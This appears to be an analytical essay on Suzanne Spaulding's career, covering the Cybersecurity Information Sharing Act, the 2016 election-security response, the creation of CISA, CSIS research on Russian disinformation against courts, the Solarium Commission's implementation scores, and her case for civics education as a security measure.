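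Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. It allows companies to monitor their own networks for threats and to share indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows the act, and competitors who exchange indicators get an antitrust exemption. Another part of the legislation required civilian agencies to adopt EINSTEIN's protections.

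The protection covers only a short list of activities, as Spaulding wanted. But the permission to share applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", almost the same phrase she had attacked in the 2007 surveillance act. Much of the privacy protection therefore has to come from the definition of an indicator and the duty to remove personal details.

The act made DHS the main channel for sharing with the government, and in March 2016 the department certified its automated system for the purpose. An indicator passes through it like this:

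1. A company's security software detects an attack and records the indicator in a standard format that other computers can read.
2. The company sends it to the DHS operations centre over a standard connection.
3. DHS software checks the submission and removes personal information that is not needed. An analyst reviews any field that the software cannot clear.
4. DHS sends the indicator to the other participants, without naming the company unless it agrees.
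5. The participants' own systems can then block the address or file, within minutes if all goes well.

The system's main advantage is speed, which matters because attackers can change servers within hours. But like EINSTEIN, it only helps against attacks that at least one organisation has already spotted.

The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods in spending bills. Paul, who now chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, refuses to support a long renewal unless it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities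 and other industries want one that lasts until 2035.

Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original law expired, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. That is mild evidence that established participants would tolerate short gaps in the law, but it is little guide to the effects of a permanent lapse, because extensions have kept the protections in force for most of the period.

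### The 2016 election

In the summer of 2016 hackers broke into the voter registration database in Illinois and copied records. Others probed election systems elsewhere, and DHS later told 21 states that Russian government hackers had targeted them. The department had no evidence that anyone had altered votes.

In August, the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, raised with state election officials the idea of designating election systems as critical infrastructure. Many objected. States run American elections, and officials such as Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, feared the designation would lead to federal control. Johnson put the idea aside and offered voluntary help, which NPPD provided. Its specialists scanned internet-facing systems for weaknesses and assessed state networks on site where states agreed. By election day, 33 states and 36 local governments had accepted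 some help.

On 7 October DHS and the director of national intelligence publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. They said most of the probing of states' systems came from servers belonging to a Russian company, but they did not yet attribute it to the Russian government. That caution made it harder to persuade sceptical state officials of the danger while there was still time to act.

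Johnson made the designation on 6 January 2017, two weeks before Spaulding left. It covers voter registration databases, voting machines, polling places, storage sites and the systems that count and report results. Election systems became part of the existing government facilities sector, so the number of sectors stayed at 16. DHS would now give election officials priority when they asked for help, and they could discuss weaknesses with the department without making them public. DHS gained no power to regulate elections, and states could still refuse its services.

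The National Association of Secretaries of State opposed the decision the following month. Its members had little reason to fear a federal takeover under the legal terms of the designation. Their stronger complaint was about the process, because Johnson had gone ahead despite objections from many of the people whose cooperation he needed. The Trump administration kept the designation.

### From NPPD to CISA

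Spaulding wanted to turn NPPD from a headquarters directorate into an operating agency, closer in status to the Coast Guard or the Secret Service. Her plan would have integrated the cyber and physical security staff more closely, strengthened the regional offices and replaced a name that meant almost nothing to outsiders. The proposal leaked in 2015 before DHS had explained it to Congress, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee complained that the department had not kept them informed.

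The committee approved a bill for a new agency in 2016, but it never reached a vote of the full House. Several other committees had authority over parts of NPPD's work and little reason to give it up. Carper had raised this problem at Spaulding's hearing, saying that 70 or 80 committees and subcommittees oversaw DHS. The House passed a new version in December 2017. The Senate followed in October 2018, and in November President Trump signed the law that turned NPPD into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Spaulding had left government almost two years earlier, so her successors had to get the bill through Congress, but the new agency closely resembled the one she had proposed.

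CISA in 2026 is weaker than its founders intended. By May it had gone 16 months without a Senate-confirmed director and had been led by three acting directors. GAO found that active staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025, leaving three-quarters of the authorised posts without an active employee. CISA cut back onsite assessments and help with cyber incidents, and companies told GAO that they had lost longtime contacts. Daniel, the head of the threat-sharing association, also reported fewer alerts from the agency and blamed a lack of staff and money. The White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts.

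CISA is about to have more authority over incident reporting than NPPD had. A 2022 law directs it to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. Such reporting to DHS was mostly voluntary in Spaulding's time. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review at the start of October 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Congress had set an October 2025 deadline for publishing it.

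## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission and CSIS, 2017 to the present

Spaulding joined CSIS as senior adviser for homeland security in October 2017, nine months after she left DHS. CSIS announced that she would lead a new initiative to strengthen the American judicial system against "active measures", a Russian term for covert political influence. The subject was unusual because most public argument about Russian interference still concerned elections. On 30 October Spaulding published an opinion article in the Washington Post titled "Don't Overlook the Kremlin's Threats to Our Courts".

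She reasoned that courts, like elections, work only if the losers accept the result. A foreign government can therefore weaken the courts without hacking any computers if it persuades enough people that judges are corrupt. A bipartisan group of experts that met at CSIS during 2017 identified a wider range of targets, including Congress and the media, and called for a "whole-of-nation strategy" in CSIS's *Countering Adversary Threats*.

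The initiative grew into the Defending Democratic Institutions project, with Spaulding as director. An early article, *How Putin Works to Weaken Faith in the Rule of Law* (Spaulding and Rishikof, 2018), opened with a case from Twin Falls, Idaho. In the summer of 2016 a Facebook group spread rumours that Syrian refugees had raped a girl there at knifepoint, and accused the prosecutor and the judge of covering it up. The group belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts on American social media.

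### Beyond the Ballot

In May 2019 the project published its main study of the problem, *Beyond the Ballot*, by Spaulding, Devi Nair and Arthur Nelson. Its evidence came largely from Twitter, which in October 2018 had released millions of tweets, dating back to mid-2014, from accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. Researchers at Clemson University had collected about three million tweets from the same network and sorted them into right-leaning and left-leaning groups.

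Spaulding and her colleagues tracked the number of tweets about the justice system and the rule of law over time and compared the peaks with events in the news. They then read the tweets to see whether the accounts were distorting an event or trying to drown it out with other topics. CSIS's companion page, *Russia's Attacks on Democratic Justice Systems*, describes this method and two other channels: the state-backed broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and public statements by Russian officials.

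Four hostile themes recurred, which Spaulding (2020) listed in *Beyond the Ballot*, a set of slides for court managers:

- The justice system tolerates and covers up crimes by immigrants.
- It carries out the work of a racist and corrupt police state.
- It supports corporate corruption.
- It is a tool of the political elite.

The first theme appeals mainly to the right and the second mainly to the left, and the Russian accounts used both.

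The researchers applied the method to the case of Kate Steinle, who died in San Francisco in 2015 after a man living in the country without legal permission shot her. San Francisco called itself a "sanctuary city", and opponents of immigration made her death part of their campaign. In 2017 a jury acquitted the man of murder and manslaughter. A Russian-linked account tweeted that the verdict had exposed corruption, with jurors "kept ignorant by activist judges and complicit liberal lawyers". Right-leaning accounts in the Russian network became more active at several points in the case, including the verdict, according to ABA Journal's *National security lawyers say Russia is ramping up attacks* (2020).

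The timing and content of the posts are good evidence that Russian accounts attacked the court and timed the attacks deliberately, but poor evidence that they changed anyone's mind. A controversial verdict makes ordinary Americans post more too, so the Russian accounts may have followed a conversation that was already under way. To tell whether they influenced the public or followed it, researchers would have to compare the Russian accounts with ordinary ones on the same days, and ask the same people about the courts before and after they saw the posts. The study mostly leaves the effect open, cautiously warning that such campaigns "could" do serious damage over time.

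Protests are a more direct measure, and the results varied. The Russian Facebook group tried and failed to organise a rally in Twin Falls. In Germany, more than a thousand people protested in January 2016 over a false story that Arab migrants had abducted and raped Lisa, a 13-year-old Russian-German girl in Berlin. Russian television broadcast the story, ten other Kremlin-sponsored outlets repeated it, and it spread through German social media. The police established that the girl had been at a friend's house, but Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, still suggested that Germany had covered up the case.

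German law limited what the police could release about a minor, which slowed their reply. The case is therefore better evidence for Spaulding's advice that courts prepare a response in advance than for any general claim about the power of fake accounts.

Another difficulty is that many of the grievances were real. Left-leaning Russian accounts became more active in 2016 after police shot Philando Castile and Alton Sterling, and one called for a complete overhaul of American justice, which many Americans also wanted. Spaulding's slides distinguish reformers, who want to improve the system, from malicious actors, who want to weaken democracy. But a court official reading an anonymous post has no reliable way to tell which motive is behind it.

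### Training the courts

The advice that Spaulding and her partners gave to courts applied to any false claim, foreign or domestic, so it mostly avoided the problem of motive. CSIS and the American Bar Association's national security committee, which Spaulding had once chaired, worked with the National Center for State Courts on online workshops. Each state's participants were to form a rapid-response team and write a playbook, and they practised on invented incidents. In her slides, Spaulding told them to lead with the facts, avoid repeating the false claim, drop the legal jargon and get to know local reporters before a crisis. She also warned them about hackers who might leak sealed documents, alter records or lock a court out of its files.

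Arizona went furthest. Its supreme court set up a task force on disinformation in September 2019, and by autumn 2020 the state's courts were using a commercial service to monitor social media and compiling contact lists for use during an attack. These steps suggest that courts took the threat seriously, but they don't show that any court has since handled a false story better.

The National Center for State Courts also commissioned surveys and focus groups, which its vice president, Jesse Rutledge, presented alongside Spaulding in September 2020. Forty-two percent of respondents considered disinformation a major threat to all the country's institutions, while 27 percent thought it was either not a major threat or media hype. Many participants were already sceptical of the justice system. One woman, shown sample posts, said they matched what she saw every day. A correction from the court would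 probably do little for people like her unless the court's conduct also changed. Spaulding's project called for institutions to live up to their ideals as well as defend themselves.

### The Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the annual defence law in 2018 to propose a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks with serious consequences. Spaulding was one of its outside experts. She had worked on the two earlier commissions, but on this one she was a commissioner and shared responsibility for the recommendations. Four sitting members of Congress also served, including both chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, so the commission had a direct route to legislation.

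The commission's report of March 2020 proposed "layered cyber deterrence", an approach meant to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of major attacks, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes it. It has three layers:

1. **Shape behaviour.** The United States works with allies to set and enforce rules for how governments act in cyberspace, so that fewer of them attempt an attack.
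2. **Deny benefits.** The government and private owners make critical infrastructure harder to break into and quicker to restore, so that an attack achieves less.
3. **Impose costs.** The country keeps the means to retaliate, including military cyber operations, so that an attacker expects to pay for it.

The second layer was closest to what Spaulding had done at NPPD. Unlike retaliation under the third layer, it doesn't require the government to identify the attacker. For example, a backup power supply works no matter who caused the failure.

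Several of the commission's proposals became law within a year. The defence law for fiscal 2021 created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate policy across agencies. It also let CISA search other civilian agencies' networks for intruders, and demand that internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable systems so that CISA could warn them. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents followed another proposal. The State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Has Progress Made Been in Federal Cybersecurity* lists among the significant steps since 2020.

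The commissioners reported jointly, so it is hard to say which proposals Spaulding influenced most. The recommendation closest to her work is that the government promote digital literacy, civics education and public awareness to make the public more resilient to foreign influence operations. In August 2020 the American Bar Association's House of Delegates passed a resolution with very similar wording that also covered domestic disinformation. Spaulding spoke at the same annual meeting and argued that democracy would collapse without informed and engaged citizens.

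### The count goes backwards

CSC 2.0, the commission's successor project, grades the government each year on the commission's 82 original recommendations. By September 2022, the government had fully carried out 30.5 percent of them, according to Edwards in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*. The figure had reached 48 percent by 2024. It had fallen to about 35 percent by the latest edition, Ma's (2025) *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, published on 22 October 2025.

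| Status of the 82 recommendations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 48% | 35% |
| Nearing implementation | 32% | 34% |
| On track | 12% | 17% |
| Remainder (limited progress or serious obstacles) | 8% | 14% |

This was the first time CSC 2.0 had found the country going backwards. Nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations lost that status, according to HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025). The completed total fell from about 39 to about 29. The two middle grades grew by about half that loss, so part of the decline comes from finished reforms becoming partly finished again. The growth of the bottom group from 8 to 14 percent is more worrying.

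CyberScoop reported that CSC 2.0 urged the Trump administration to reverse its cuts to cybersecurity staff and budgets. It also called on the government to restore funding for CISA and the State Department's cyber work, and to bring back the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where officials and companies had discussed security in confidence.

Stronger legal authority for the national cyber director was first on the list for Congress and the administration. Ma partly blamed "weak statutory authorities" for the trouble. The national director that the Deutch commission proposed in 1999 would have had a similar weakness.

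The percentages are a limited measure of security. CSC 2.0 is grading its own predecessor's agenda, and it counts a new White House office the same as a minor administrative fix. A recommendation can also count as implemented without preventing any attacks. Still, the 2025 decline is informative, because CSC 2.0 has an interest in showing the commission's influence and little reason to exaggerate how much of the commission's work has been undone.

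### Civics as a security measure

Since 2017, Spaulding has argued for civic education more persistently than for any of her other proposals. In December 2020, she and Nair wrote in *Bad Idea* that civics had suffered partly because the shock of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, led the United States to put science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) first. Her project used money from Craig Newmark Philanthropies to set up an initiative that treats civics as a security matter, according to CSIS's *Civics as a National Security Imperative*. In May 2022 it launched Civics at Work, which asks employers to teach civics to their staff, on the grounds that people trust their employer more than the government or the media. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was the first business leader to sign up.

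The fullest version of the argument is a November 2024 report, *Building Civics Concepts into STEM and the Tech Sector* (Spaulding and Reynal, 2024), which followed two private meetings with people from business, government and universities. The Paladin Global Institute paid for it, according to CSIS's page for the report.

Spaulding and Reynal argue that foreign influence operations work by turning distrust into cynicism, which leads citizens to stop holding institutions to account. People who know how the system works and feel some responsibility for it are more likely to demand repairs than to give up. In their view, engineers and scientists need this knowledge more than most because they build the systems everyone else uses to communicate. Engineers and scientists also have expertise that lawmakers lack. Spaulding and Reynal call for more "translators" who can explain technology to policymakers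 and policy to technologists.

The evidence that civics education is in poor shape is strong. In 2022, only 22 percent of eighth-graders scored as proficient on the national civics assessment. In a 2023 survey, 65 percent of adults could name all three branches of government. The federal government spends roughly $50 per pupil on STEM in schools and about 50 cents on civics.

The evidence that civics lessons would make the country safer is much weaker. Spaulding and Reynal point out that trust has fallen while civics education has declined. They note that in 2024 only 28 percent of adults were satisfied with how American democracy was working, and 9 percent had much confidence in Congress. But people who understand Congress may distrust it because of what it does. The report does not cite a trial in which people who had taken a civics course were better at resisting disinformation.

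The Sputnik explanation is also incomplete. Spaulding and Reynal themselves give other reasons for the decline, including better salaries in technical jobs and the political sensitivity of civics. They also mention the 1950 law that created the National Science Foundation, which predates Sputnik.

The most useful test Spaulding and Reynal discuss comes from Britain, where the British Computer Society accredits university courses only if students learn about the legal, social and ethical issues of computing. Tom McEwan and Sandra Cairncross of Edinburgh Napier University found that technical students were often reluctant to engage with this material, and that many remained cavalier about digital copyright. Spaulding and Reynal suggest that the students lacked a sense of civic responsibility, which would have given them a reason to care about ethics. Another possibility is that students treat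 any compulsory extra subject as a formality, in which case compulsory civics would do no better.

Spaulding and Reynal's most concrete proposal is a similar requirement. They want to add civics to the criteria for a designation that the NSA and DHS award to universities with strong cybersecurity programmes. The designation helps universities attract students and federal money, so they would probably comply quickly, but the British experience gives little assurance about what students would learn. A project at a high school in Knoxville, Tennessee, looks more promising. Pupils there investigated why their city lacked pavements, and had to study post-war history, building codes and engineering to find out.

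Partisan conflict is a further obstacle for teachers. In one survey the report cites, 92 percent said they would shut down classroom discussion of contentious subjects to avoid it, and only 28 percent thought parents would support lessons about current elections. The content of civics is also disputed. The America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Civics Education to Revitalize Our Republic* agrees with Spaulding that America's enemies have tried to undermine faith in the country's traditions, but considers much of today's civics teaching inadequate or ideologically captured. Left and right can therefore both support civics as a security measure and still disagree about what to teach.

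The 2024 report also contains Spaulding's clearest published position on artificial intelligence. She and Reynal wrote that AI could make government more efficient and open but, if "left unchecked or misused", could easily concentrate power in a few hands and allow surveillance and manipulation on an unprecedented scale. They cited facial recognition systems that had led to the arrest of innocent Black Americans, and a criminal justice algorithm in Broward County, Florida, that mislabeled Black defendants as "high risk" at twice the rate of white defendants. They proposed no specific limits on the technology, but wanted the public to help set the rules and schools to use AI as a case study in civics.

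### Current post and outside roles

Spaulding is now a senior adviser for CSIS's Defense and Security Department, according to her CSIS biography. It lists her as a former director of the Defending Democratic Institutions project, a post she still held in November 2024. CSIS also lists Nair and Reynal as former staff, so the project has at least lost most of the team behind its main reports.

In 2024 she still commented regularly on cyberattacks and elections. In March she took part in discussions of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure, and in August news outlets sought her comments after the Trump campaign said that Iranians had hacked it. Her CSIS page lists less from 2025, and its latest item is an event on 2 May about whether the rule of law helps or hinders national security. She had been arguing since her 2007 testimony on surveillance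 that it helps.

When she joined CSIS, Spaulding also sat on the board of George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, on the advisory board of Harvard's Defending Digital Democracy project and in the Aspen Institute's Homeland Security Group. Her current biography adds the Homeland Security Experts Group and "a number of corporate boards and advisory boards", without naming the companies. Some policies she supports, such as more spending on infrastructure security, could benefit firms that sell it, and readers can't tell from the biography whether she advises any of them.
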